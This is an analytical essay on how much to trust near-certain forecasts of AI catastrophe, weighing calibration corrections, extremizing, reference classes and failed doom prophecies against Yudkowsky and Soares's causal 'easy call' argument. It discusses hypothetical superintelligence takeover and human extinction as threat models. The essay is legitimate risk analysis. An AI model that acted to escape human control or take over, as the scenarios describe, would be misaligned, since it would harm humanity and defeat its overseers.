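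Alexander replied that people who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million are wrong about 5 percent of the time, which makes them 50,000 times too confident. He asked readers to imagine writing a million predictions about the technology of the next century, all as hard as "there will not be superintelligent AI". At 25 to a page, the predictions would fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace*, and someone justified in claiming a one-in-a-million chance of error should expect about one mistake in all 27.

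Alexander acknowledged that million-to-one confidence is sometimes justified, as when someone says that a particular stranger won't win the lottery. He explained that a lottery has a known number of tickets and exactly one winner, so the tiny probability comes from a model that everyone has good reason to trust. A tiny probability for AI also needs a model, he argued, and the person who gives it must be just as sure that the model is right. He described investment bankers who put the chance of their trading strategy missing its targets in a given year at 1 in 10¹³⁵. The strategy failed the next year, when the financial crisis arrived.

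Part of his case rests on contradictory beliefs rather than trivia. In a survey of some 1,400 readers of the forum LessWrong, about 80 were at least 99.9 percent certain that intelligent aliens exist elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9 percent certain that they don't. One group must be wrong, so at least 80 of these 250 answers, or 32 percent, are false, whichever group it is. The same reasoning applies to people who are near-certain that superintelligence would kill everyone and people who are near-certain that it wouldn't. One of those groups must also be wrong, but the calculation can't show which.

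The correction formula adjusts estimates by less than Alexander's factor of 50,000 because it takes the starting probability into account. With the same b of 0.30, a stated risk of catastrophe of 0.4 percent becomes 2.4 percent from a start of 5 percent, and 16 percent from a start of 50 percent. A stated risk of one in a million becomes 0.2 percent from a start of 5 percent, which is about 2,000 times the stated figure but still small.

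If the formula applies to both sides, it brings their estimates closer together but doesn't show which side is right. The odds given by a person at 95 percent are more than 4,700 times those given by a person at 0.4 percent. After correction the ratio is about 13, whatever starting probability the two people share. Their corrected estimates are 24 and 2.4 percent if they both start from 5 percent, and 71 and 16 percent if they start from 50 percent.

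Alexander used Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of leading AI researchers to estimate the risk of existential catastrophe at about 4 percent. The people he criticized put the chance of even the first step, the arrival of human-level AI, at one in a million. Anyone who finds his argument against that estimate convincing has an equally good reason to reject an estimate of 99.9999 percent.

### Do predicted upheavals deserve extra doubt?

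People with low estimates can reply that near-certainty that a catastrophe will happen is a far more extraordinary judgment than near-certainty that it won't. Most predicted upheavals never happen, so a person who dismisses every one will be right nearly every time without knowing much. Tetlock's hedgehogs predicted change too often, and vivid scenarios led even his foxes to overestimate the chance of it.

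In the formula, this reply is an argument for a low start. From a start of 1 percent, the estimate of 0.4 percent rises only to 0.8, while the estimate of 95 percent falls to 9. The listener applies the same b to both people, so this asymmetry is legitimate if the low start is, and it requires no special rule for pessimists. In some fields, researchers can measure the asymmetry. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* fits a second number alongside b to capture whether events happen more or less often than prices imply. Quiz data can't provide that number because the order in which the experimenter lists the two answers is arbitrary.

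But confident claims that something won't happen also have a bad reputation. *Overconfident Pessimism*, a forum essay on technology forecasts, quotes Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", 18 years before a reactor first generated electricity. It also quotes Wilbur Wright's admission that in 1901, two years before the brothers flew, he told his brother that man would not fly for fifty years. The essay suggests that Wright looked closely at the problem, saw no solution and mistook his own ignorance for evidence that the problem was very hard.

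These striking examples were chosen because they were wrong. A reader of the essay asked how anyone could call such scientists overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. The writer agreed and withdrew the accusation, since it depends on how all the scientists' other predictions turned out. The remaining charge is inconsistency, because a scientist can't claim that nobody knows much about the future of technology and also be sure that a particular technology is more than fifty years away. That is a good argument against people who are certain that superintelligence is far off, but a weaker one against people who expect it soon and think humanity will survive.

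A stronger reply is that someone has to decide which outcome counts as the upheaval. Alexander compares prediction to throwing darts, where even a poor player can be confident of hitting red if nearly the whole target is red. A skeptic sees extinction as a tiny patch on a target that is otherwise survival. Yudkowsky and Soares see survival as the tiny patch, because they think almost any goals a superintelligence might have would lead to human extinction. The low starting probability depends on the skeptic's picture being right, and a list of failed prophecies supports that picture only if superintelligence resembles what the prophets feared.

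Doubt about the picture itself limits how low an estimate can reasonably go. Take someone who is 95 percent sure that AI catastrophe belongs with the failed prophecies, of which one in a thousand comes true, and who would put the risk at 20 percent if it doesn't belong there. The total is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.011

or 1.1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the 5 percent chance of having chosen the wrong comparison. The same sum works at the other end. Someone who is 95 percent sure of an argument that makes catastrophe 99.9 percent likely, and who would otherwise say 20 percent, should say about 96 percent. A good record for "it won't happen" can support an estimate of 1 percent, but it can hardly support one in a million.

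### Why forecasters push averages the other way

Professional forecasting teams often "extremize" their forecasts, which is the opposite of what calibration critics recommend. They average many people's probabilities and move the result closer to 0 or 100 percent. The Good Judgment Project did this with its volunteers' forecasts. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) multiply the log-odds of the average by a factor a greater than 1. When the starting probability is 50 percent, this is the correction formula with a in place of b.

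One reason an average of forecasts can be too cautious is that the forecasters hold different pieces of the evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates this with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, and both flips come up heads. Each expert correctly gives the next flip a 2 in 3 chance of heads, so the average is also 2 in 3. Someone who knew about both flips would say 3 in 4, so the average is too cautious even though neither expert made a mistake.

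The other reason is noise near the ends of the scale. If two people both believe something with 99 percent confidence, but one errs upwards by 2 in log-odds and the other errs downwards by 2, they will say 99.9 and 93 percent. Their average is 96.5 percent, which is too low. The median of a large group doesn't have this problem, but Baron and colleagues found that even medians needed extremizing. They concluded that missing information must also play a part.

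They estimated the best value of *a* from 80 two-option questions in the first year of the tournament. For forecasters who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question, the best value was 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median. For the rest, it was 3.08 and 2.34. Extremizing improved the Brier score of the self-rated experts' mean from 0.187 to 0.148, though this was measured on the same questions used to choose *a*. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, cites that freedom to choose *a* as a reason for skepticism. Later work found cases where the best value was below 1. Baron and colleagues presume that this was because the individual judgments were much too extreme to begin with.

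*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) argues mathematically that, under its model, a small push towards the extremes is more likely to improve a combined forecast than to harm it. The push doesn't always help, and its effect depends heavily on how much information the forecasters share. Lichtendahl and colleagues give an example in which two experts predict whether the next borrower will default. Each has seen two earlier loans, including one that both saw, which ended in default. The first expert's other loan also ended in default, but the second expert's was repaid. If they started with no knowledge of the default rate, the first should say 75 percent and the second 50, for an average of 62.5. But together they have seen two defaults in three loans, which supports 60 percent. The average is too high because it counts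 the shared default twice, so in this case it should be made less extreme.

Tetlock applied the same principle in the tournament. He thinks that the more diverse the information behind a set of forecasts, the further one can extremize their average, meaning move it toward 0% or 100%. Extremizing did little for superforecasters, who know one another's arguments.

Extremizing a group's average forecast should move it further from the starting probability, so the result depends on what that probability is. In a place where it rains on 20 percent of days, an average forecast of 30 percent means that the forecasters have seen signs of rain. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) uses this case to show that the average should go up, although it is below 50 percent. A critic might want to extremize the 5 percent average for extinction in the survey of AI researchers by multiplying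 its log-odds by 1.78, the factor for the experts' median. This gives 0.5 percent, but it assumes a starting probability of 50 percent. If the right starting probability for extinction from AI is 1 percent, the researchers' 5 percent is a sign that they have found reasons to worry, and the same factor raises it to 16 percent.

Extremizing can turn the same survey result of 5 percent into 0.5 percent or 16 percent, depending on whether the starting probability is 50 percent or 1 percent. Lichtendahl and colleagues criticize earlier methods for either assuming a starting probability of 50 percent or omitting one. There is also a case for leaving the 5 percent unchanged, because AI researchers read many of the same papers and nobody has a set of past extinctions from which to estimate the extremizing factor.

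None of this supports raising one person's estimate of 95 percent. Extremizing makes up for information spread across a group, but a single person's estimate already includes everything that person knows. Baron and colleagues point out that individual overconfidence works in the opposite direction. Multiplying the log-odds of a lone 95 percent by 1.78 would misapply a group correction to an individual and give 99.5 percent.

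Agreement between several near-certain people can count for more than any one of their estimates if they reached those estimates independently. Suppose two people both say 95 percent based on entirely different evidence, and a listener who starts at 5 percent discounts each of them with a b of 0.30. Each estimate multiplies the listener's odds by about 6, so the listener ends up at about 65 percent. If the two rely on the same evidence, the second estimate adds nothing, and the listener stays at the 24 percent reached after the first. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book together and defend the same arguments, so their agreement is much closer to the case of shared evidence.

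## Which past judgments resemble an estimate of AI catastrophe

The critics' second premise is that near-certain estimates of AI catastrophe are a kind of judgment that often fails. But any one estimate belongs to many kinds. When Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, their statement is a confident expert forecast, a prediction of disaster, a claim about a new technology, a verdict that a design will fail, and the conclusion of a long argument. Judgments of these kinds have come true at very different rates, and for some kinds nobody has recorded the rate.

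### The reference-class problem

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The Victorian logician John Venn showed how two such classes can conflict. Suppose nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira get sicker there, while nine out of ten people with consumption who move there get better. John Smith is English and has consumption. Both figures can be correct, yet his chance of benefiting from the move is 10 percent based on the first and 90 percent based on the second.

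If a claim X belongs to classes A and B, someone can know P(X | A) and P(X | B) exactly and still not know which to use. They need P(X | A and B), but when few cases belong to both classes, the two known figures barely constrain it. Collecting records of English people with consumption would help Smith, but he also has an age, an occupation and a family history, and each added detail shrinks the sample until it contains only him.

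Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as frequency. If a probability is just someone's credence, and nothing constrains what that credence should be, the problem disappears, but so does any reason to act on the number. If evidence has to constrain the credence, the person must again choose a reference class. Hájek thinks we can stop asking what the probability of X really is, because P(X | A) and P(X | B) are correct answers to different questions. He concedes that this doesn't tell someone who has to act which answer to rely on.

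*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for people who make many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can accept that limitation, but it matters for AI catastrophe, which is an individual case.

Critics often call their comparisons with past cases the "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) complains that the term now covers too many methods. It originally meant ignoring the details of a case and looking at the statistics of similar ones. He found people using it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. By his estimate, only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class, and the others benefit from a reputation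 for reliability that they haven't earned. He would call a comparison an analogy if it rests on few cases or a loose similarity.

A reviewer of Kokotajlo's post replied that the distinction between the two views is still useful and that asking people to be more specific would be enough. Kokotajlo called this proposal sensible but kept his own. Either way, his standard is a good test of the objection to near-certain estimates. "Nothing ever happens" is a rule of thumb without a dataset, and Shariatmadari's list of prophecies is a handful of analogies that he chose because the prophecies failed.

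### Experts' confident forecasts

Of the events that Tetlock's political experts considered certain, 73 percent happened. These experts resemble the people who make near-certain claims about AI in that both groups have spent years on a contested subject whose outcome depends partly on what governments and companies do.

The events are less alike, because the experts mostly forecast things that had happened many times before. They also had three outcomes to choose from, so even a random guess would be right a third of the time. A person who predicts one particular fate for humanity has neither advantage. The 73 percent may therefore be too high for such a prediction, unless the arguments about AI are much better than the experts' arguments about politics.

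### Paul Ehrlich and the famines of the 1970s

Predictions of civilizational disaster resemble the AI claim more closely in content. One of the most famous came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who had made his name studying butterflies. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". He later expected 65 million of the dead to be Americans, according to Retro Report.

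Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* cites economist Stephen Devereux's widely accepted estimate that famines killed four to five million people in that decade, mostly because of war. Even if "hundreds of millions" means only 200 million, Ehrlich's forecast was at least 40 times too high. The share of people who were hungry fell from about one in four when the book appeared to about one in ten when the magazine looked back at it, although the population had more than doubled.

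Ehrlich objected that people quoted his scenarios as predictions. The book did tell readers that the scenarios were only possibilities, which can't be scored as right or wrong. But the opening passage was not a scenario, and in 1970 he told CBS News that "the end" would come sometime in the next 15 years. Later editions moved the famines to the 1980s (Cambridge Blog, 2017). Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009), in *The Population Bomb Revisited*, maintained that the basic message had become even more important. A fair count has to use the original deadline, because otherwise a forecaster could avoid ever being wrong by postponing the date.

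Like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *The Population Bomb* is a short book for a general audience that predicts mass death and argues that existing remedies will fail. Ehrlich was wrong because he underestimated how far farmers could raise yields with better seeds, fertilizer and irrigation. Someone who thinks AI developers will also solve problems as they appear can reasonably cite his mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that farmers could learn over many harvests, but nobody gets a second attempt after losing control of a superintelligence.

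Ehrlich is only one case, and people remember him because he was so wrong. Estimating a hit rate requires predictions collected without regard to how they turned out. *Apocalypse now* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) came closer to this with 79 forecasts of climate-related catastrophe dating back to 1970. By the end of 2020, the deadlines of 48 had passed without the predicted catastrophe. If those 48 were independent, a hit rate above about 6 percent would be hard to reconcile with zero successes. They aren't fully independent, because people who make such forecasts read one another's work. Some of the forecasters also acknowledged uncertainty, so not all of the forecasts were near-certain.

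### Nobody can record a correct prediction of extinction

Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure". This is literally true of forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to observe a correct one. The share of such forecasts that have come true is therefore useless as a measure of risk.

Failed predictions of human extinction can't help distinguish a high risk from a low one, because only survivors can count them. Suppose ten people each predicted that humanity would die out by a certain date, and all ten dates have passed. The chance that all ten predictions would fail was 90 percent if each had a 1 percent chance of coming true, and about one in a thousand if each had a 50 percent chance. If we ignored the need for a survivor, this record would seem to favour the lower risk by a factor of more than 900. Given that someone survived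 to count the predictions, however, all ten are certain to have failed at either level of risk.

Philosophers disagree about whether to reason from the mere fact of survival or from what a survivor would see. A critic can avoid that dispute by looking at how close the predicted disaster came. Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. If that had been likely, most survivors would have seen a narrow escape, with the nanotechnology nearly finished or barely under control. In 2010 nobody was close to building it, which is evidence that the prediction was poor even if survival itself is not evidence.

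Disasters short of extinction also leave witnesses. If hundreds of millions had starved in the 1970s, billions would have lived to record that Ehrlich was right. His failed prediction therefore counts in full as evidence, as does any failed forecast of a war, plague or collapse that most people would have survived. These failures are relevant to AI to the extent that people who predict extinction make the same mistakes, such as underestimating how well societies adapt. They are less relevant if a superintelligence would act too fast for anyone to adapt.

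Some warnings of lesser disasters do come true. In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Jacob Zucker recalls that on January 31, 2020, the news site Vox asked on Twitter whether the new coronavirus would become a deadly pandemic and answered "No". A week later, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote that the death toll could reach the tens of thousands. That seemed alarming then, but millions eventually died. Zucker accepts that most predicted catastrophes never arrive, but he thinks it is a mistake to assume this when an event has no close precedent. COVID and Ehrlich's failure are both hand-picked examples, so together they show only that the hit rate for lesser disasters is above zero.

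### Warnings that prevent disasters, and conditions that are never met

A good warning can also look like a failed prediction because people acted on it. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 30 would come true if everyone ignored them. Governments act on half of the warnings, chosen at random, and always avert the danger. Only 15 disasters happen, so the warnings seem to be right 15 percent of the time instead of 30. Leaving out the 50 warnings that governments acted on would restore the correct rate, with 15 disasters among the other 50. In practice, though, governments probably respond to the most credible warnings, so counting only the ignored ones will make experts look less accurate than they are.

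Shariatmadari counts the Y2K bug among the failed prophecies, but programmers spent years repairing software before 2000. The quiet New Year alone doesn't show how much would have gone wrong without those repairs.

Ehrlich has used this defence. A biography on PaperBackSwap reports his claim that the famines were less serious partly because birth rates fell, as his book had urged. But this doesn't fit his original prediction. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) quotes him as saying that the starvation would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Lower birth rates also could have done little for most of the people he expected to die, because he said in 1969 that they had already been born.

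Conditional claims need separate treatment because they can't be scored until their condition is met. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence. Nobody has, so the thesis has neither failed nor succeeded, and a lasting ban on building one would keep it unscored. Ehrlich predicted famines by a certain date, without conditions, so we can call his prediction a failure.

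### New technologies

Technology forecasts seem a natural comparison, and at least one list of them was not selected for its failures. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. The technology forecaster Richard Albright later assembled a panel, which judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, though about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. Because "very likely" doesn't specify a probability, some of the forecasts may have fallen short of near-certainty.

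A more serious drawback of this class is that its forecasts are about the arrival of technologies. Kahn and Wiener predicted which inventions would arrive, and the famous blunders by Rutherford and Wilbur Wright were also about arrival. Such records help in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligence but don't bear directly on what it would do. To judge its effects, a critic would need a record of confident forecasts about the effects of new technologies, and such forecasts are much harder to score than a forecast of when the first flight would happen.

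### Designs that will fail

Yudkowsky and Soares might prefer to be compared with engineers who look at a plan for a bridge and say it will fall down, since they too claim that a certain way of building something will not work. Yampolskiy's point about bug-free software suggests a similar comparison. Failure is the usual outcome in this class, so it is success that needs explaining. An engineer who predicted trouble on the first flight of an untested rocket would not seem alarmist.

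It is hard to measure how often engineers' warnings are right because the people in charge usually change a design after an engineer condemns it. When they leave it unchanged, they may have good reason to ignore the engineer, so the remaining cases are a biased sample.

The comparison also assumes that AI researchers know their subject as well as bridge engineers know theirs. An engineer can calculate the load at which a beam will break and can check the theory against thousands of broken beams. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would want. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that this ignorance is a reason to expect failure, since people who don't understand a rocket seldom build one that works. But a system can fail in many ways without killing everyone, so an argument from poor engineering supports the conclusion that AI won't do what its makers intended much better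 than it supports the conclusion that everyone will die.

### Conclusions of long arguments

An argument with several steps can have an improbable conclusion even when each step seems convincing. The Argument counts three main premises in Yudkowsky and Soares's case. If each has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 73 percent. For that chance to reach 95 percent, each premise would need a probability of about 98 percent.

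Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, takes this further by treating the probability of each step as uncertain. His best estimate for catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. An invented example shows how such a result can arise. Suppose an argument has three steps, and each step is equally likely to have a true probability of 5 or 95 percent. The average for each step is 50 percent, so the average for the whole chain is 12.5 percent. But in seven of the eight combinations, at least one step has a probability of 5 percent, which brings the overall risk below 5 percent. The risk is high, at 86 percent, only if all three steps are at 95 percent.

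Bates concludes that averages mislead in cases like this, and they do describe the typical case poorly. But someone making a single bet without knowing which of the eight combinations is real should still use the average, 12.5 percent, because the one bad combination contributes most of the danger.

Splitting a claim into steps can also bias the answer. A skeptic can list ten things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, give each a 90 percent chance, and multiply them to get only a 35 percent chance of extinction. A pessimist can use the same method to get a 35 percent chance of survival, by listing ten things that must all go right. No one has counted how often the conclusions of long arguments turn out to be true, and the rate would surely be different for mathematical arguments than for political ones.

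### How far the choice of class changes the answer

The table gives the hit rates that a reader might apply to a near-certain claim about AI. The first three rows come from counts, although the third includes claims that weren't near-certain.

| Class of judgment | Implied hit rate | Main weakness as a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Political experts' sure things | 73% | Familiar events, short horizons, three outcomes |
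| Innovations that Kahn and Wiener called very likely | Under 50% (computing and communications: about 80%) | About arrival, not effects |
| Forecasts of climate catastrophe with expired deadlines | 0 of 48, so probably under 6% | Correct forecasts of extinction could never appear |
| Engineers' verdicts that a design will fail | Not known | Builders change the designs that engineers condemn |
| Conclusions of long arguments | Not known; 73% for three steps at 90% each | Depends on how someone divides the argument |

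The figures range from almost zero to about 80 percent, so when a critic says that near-certain claims "of this kind" come true 5 percent of the time, that number depends mostly on which claims the critic chose to count.

The two rates also cover different kinds of events. The 73 percent partly reflects how common the experts' favoured outcomes are in general, and the zero partly reflects how rare catastrophes are. Someone who applies a class's hit rate directly and then lowers the result because catastrophes are rare counts that rarity twice.

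### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using any estimate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that no reference class is good enough for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways: pointing to past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

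They admit that no event, even one that looks ordinary in hindsight, has a single correct reference class. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. But they think extinction caused by AI is much further from anything in the historical record than a Greek exit would be. In their view, we can't use animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or mass-casualty accidents to judge whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

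Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because the same physics governs both. There is no similar record of small AI takeovers, and no law for extrapolating from small takeovers to a large one.

Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and their judgments vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and financial rewards for persuading others.

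Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record also cannot show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the first would score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. This assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both alike, and by the same reasoning about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. That is still far more questions than any tournament has asked, so their conclusion holds.

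That point applies to small risks, however. If someone gives a 95 percent chance to events that really have a 1 percent chance, the error is easy to detect, because a single event is about 20 times as likely not to happen at 1 percent as at 95 percent. The only reason near-certain forecasters of AI catastrophe haven't been tested this way is that no comparable questions have resolved.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or forecast it. They deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those who cite a high risk. Ehrlich's case shows why this matters. In *The Population Bomb*, he called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". According to Smithsonian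 magazine, the alarm he helped spread contributed to abuses. India sterilized more than eight million people in 1975 alone, in a period when many states required the operation for access to water, electricity or medical care.

But a burden of proof is a rule for governments, and a private reader deciding how worried to be has no reason to ignore half of the possible biases.

*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, which treats a probability as a measure of someone's uncertainty and doesn't require a record of similar cases. This dismissal is too quick, because Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They object to basing laws on numbers that nobody can justify to the people the laws would restrict. *A Case for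 Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), by Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, offers a more practical reply. She argues that probabilities help hold people to account by showing who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement other tools such as scenario planning. Her case is strongest for questions that will resolve soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development and say that these would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asks how they can be confident about what would raise the risk if it is too uncertain to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agrees, but adds that such policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

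### A lower estimate, a middling one or none

A government that declines to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe must still decide whether to restrict AI. Suppose a restriction would cost c and would have probability s of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen and cause a loss of L. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the restriction is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above c / (s × L). A government that weighs costs this way and chooses not to restrict AI is acting as though the probability is below that figure, even if it has never stated an estimate. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that we should dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores. In practice that would usually mean acting as if the risk were low, which is itself a forecast. Zucker likewise says that insisting we just don't know is a way of avoiding error,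 not a sign of humility.

Ignorance doesn't justify an estimate of 50 percent either, because the result depends on how the possible outcomes are divided. Treating catastrophe and no catastrophe as equally likely gives 50 percent, but treating extinction, permanent loss of control and continued human control as equally likely gives 67 percent for catastrophe. Averaging the hit rates in the table has a similar flaw, because adding another class of failed prophecies would lower the average without adding any knowledge about AI.

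Uncertainty about the class does make it harder to justify an extreme estimate. Imagine a reader who thinks the best comparison is probably with engineers, and assumes that their near-certain warnings are right 99 percent of the time. The reader gives a 10 percent weight to the possibility that failed disaster predictions, with a hit rate of 5 percent, are the better guide. The total is

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.896

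which is already below 90 percent. With a weight of 30 percent on the disaster predictions, it falls to 71. Doubt about the class limits very low estimates in the same way.

The critics can therefore defend a figure lower than 95 percent without agreeing on which class of past judgments to use, as long as the classes with poor records deserve real weight. They can't justify a figure as low as 2 percent this way, because that requires putting almost all the weight on failed prophecies. The defenders can avoid lowering their estimate only by showing that none of the poor records applies, perhaps because a sound argument makes the record of other people's judgments irrelevant.

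## Whether a reasoned argument about a new kind of event is exempt

Defenders of the near-certain estimates say that a forecasting record is the wrong thing to ask for, and they seldom claim a better one than other people have. People agree that an ice cube in a warm drink will melt without checking how often confident people are right, because the reason it will melt is plain. If the case for AI catastrophe is just as plain to someone who has followed it, they argue, the failures of political experts and of people who predicted famines are irrelevant to it.

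### Easy calls

Yudkowsky, Soares and Harms have each supplied parts of this defence. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Some outcomes are easy to predict even when nobody can predict the path to them.
2. Such predictions rest on an understanding of causes, so they don't need similar past cases.
3. What a superintelligence built with present methods would do to humanity is an outcome of this kind.
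4. Someone who has checked the causal argument should therefore go by the argument, whatever the hit rate of other near-certain judgments.

The ice cube example comes from the introduction to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", according to *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement to the book. In a passage quoted in the review *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody can calculate the exact path taken, "but we know where almost all paths lead". They think successful forecasters look for aspects of the future that are easy calls in this sense.

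Chess is an example that involves intelligence. A beginner playing a modern chess engine can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but everyone can predict that the engine will win.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on causes and resemblance

The idea that causes matter more than resemblance is older than the book. Yudkowsky (2005) argued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, part of a mailing-list exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, that statistics about past cases help only when the cases are nearly repeated draws from one source. He said that no past situation is that similar to the arrival of AI, and that people who offer analogies tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be. He concluded that any attempt to predict when AI will arrive is bound to fail.

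Three years later the two men debated AI at length on a blog they shared. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished three kinds of prediction. Engineers who understand every part precisely can calculate something new, such as the path of the first Moon rocket. People doing a familiar sort of task, where excessive optimism is common, do better to ask how such tasks turned out before. But when something is new and the underlying causes have changed, he thought neither method works, and the best anyone can do is picture the causes and draw "loose, qualitative conclusions", and only where the support is much stronger on one side.

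His example was Moore's law, the long, steady growth in computing power produced by human engineers. He argued that if minds running a million times faster took over the engineers' work, progress ought to speed up, however long the old trend had lasted. He was confident of that but wouldn't predict the new rate.

He also contrasted two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One person predicts it because other people who drank hemlock died. The other has never seen a hemlock death but predicts it from knowing what the poison's molecules do to the junction between nerve and muscle.

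Hanson replied that everyone draws on old things to reason about new ones, so the important questions are which features someone attends to and whether attending to them has worked before. You judge how hard a hammer hits by its length and the mass of its head, but you decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm by whether it conducts electricity. Hanson said that his own concepts came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, while Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had worked out himself and few others had adopted.

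Hanson grouped AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had brought a sudden jump in growth. Yudkowsky answered that putting all these under one name came close to assuming the conclusion. He called such disputes "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Someone who compares AI with farming expects the whole economy to speed up, while someone who compares it with the origin of life expects a break with everything before. One participant in these disputes had compared it with religious prophecies of a new world, and so expected nothing to happen.

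The 2008 debate was about whether a single AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, which is a narrower question than extinction. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10. Yudkowsky reasoned from causes to defend a possibility that Hanson had nearly dismissed. Using the same kind of reasoning to support a 95 percent or higher chance of catastrophe is a much stronger claim, and it is harder to defend given Yudkowsky's own rule that new things permit only loose conclusions. He could answer that "everyone dies" is a loose conclusion because it gives no date or method.

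### Harms on the authors' confidence

Harms thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence is irrelevant, since their book defends a claim about the world. He says their pessimism comes from many years of looking hard for solutions and finding none, and he doesn't want readers to adopt it from one short book. He thinks Bentham's Bulldog is badly placed to call that pessimism excessive, because he knows almost nothing about those years or what the two believed beforehand.

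This is a believable account of how Yudkowsky and Soares became so sure, but it undercuts the exemption, which relies on the reader checking the argument. If their confidence depends on years of experience that a short book can't convey, the reader can't check it and has to take it on trust, which is when a record of similar judgments is useful. Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote the book to cover the entire core argument. If it does, a careful reader who ends up at 40 percent hasn't missed anything essential.

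One of Harms's readers once asked Yudkowsky at a conference why his estimate was so high, and got an answer about rockets that didn't seem to explain it. The reader pointed out that many capable researchers also know of no alignment proposal that works, yet aren't 99 percent sure of catastrophe. Someone else replied that those researchers are mistaken to place substantial hope in unknown unknowns.

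A failed search is stronger evidence the more likely it was to succeed. Suppose a person starts at even odds on whether a solution is within reach, and thinks researchers had a 50 percent chance of finding a reachable one by now. Their failure raises the probability that no solution is within reach to 67 percent. Raising it to 99 percent would take a search with about a 99 percent chance of finding a reachable solution. Harms describes MIRI as one of the few organizations that has made alignment a priority, which doesn't suggest a search that thorough.

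### What makes an easy call easy

Some predictions are clearly easy, but a long record supports the standard examples, as well as a causal explanation. People have watched ice melt throughout history, and chess engines have beaten strong players in many games. It is hard to say how confident anyone should be in the explanation without the record. The reviewer in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* calls the ice cube a great starting point, but objects that the comparison suggests the certainty of a natural law.

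The chess example also supports only part of the argument, that a superintelligence could defeat humanity if it tried. Because the rules of chess give the engine and the beginner opposite aims, the example doesn't show whether a superintelligence would want anything that humanity's survival would obstruct.

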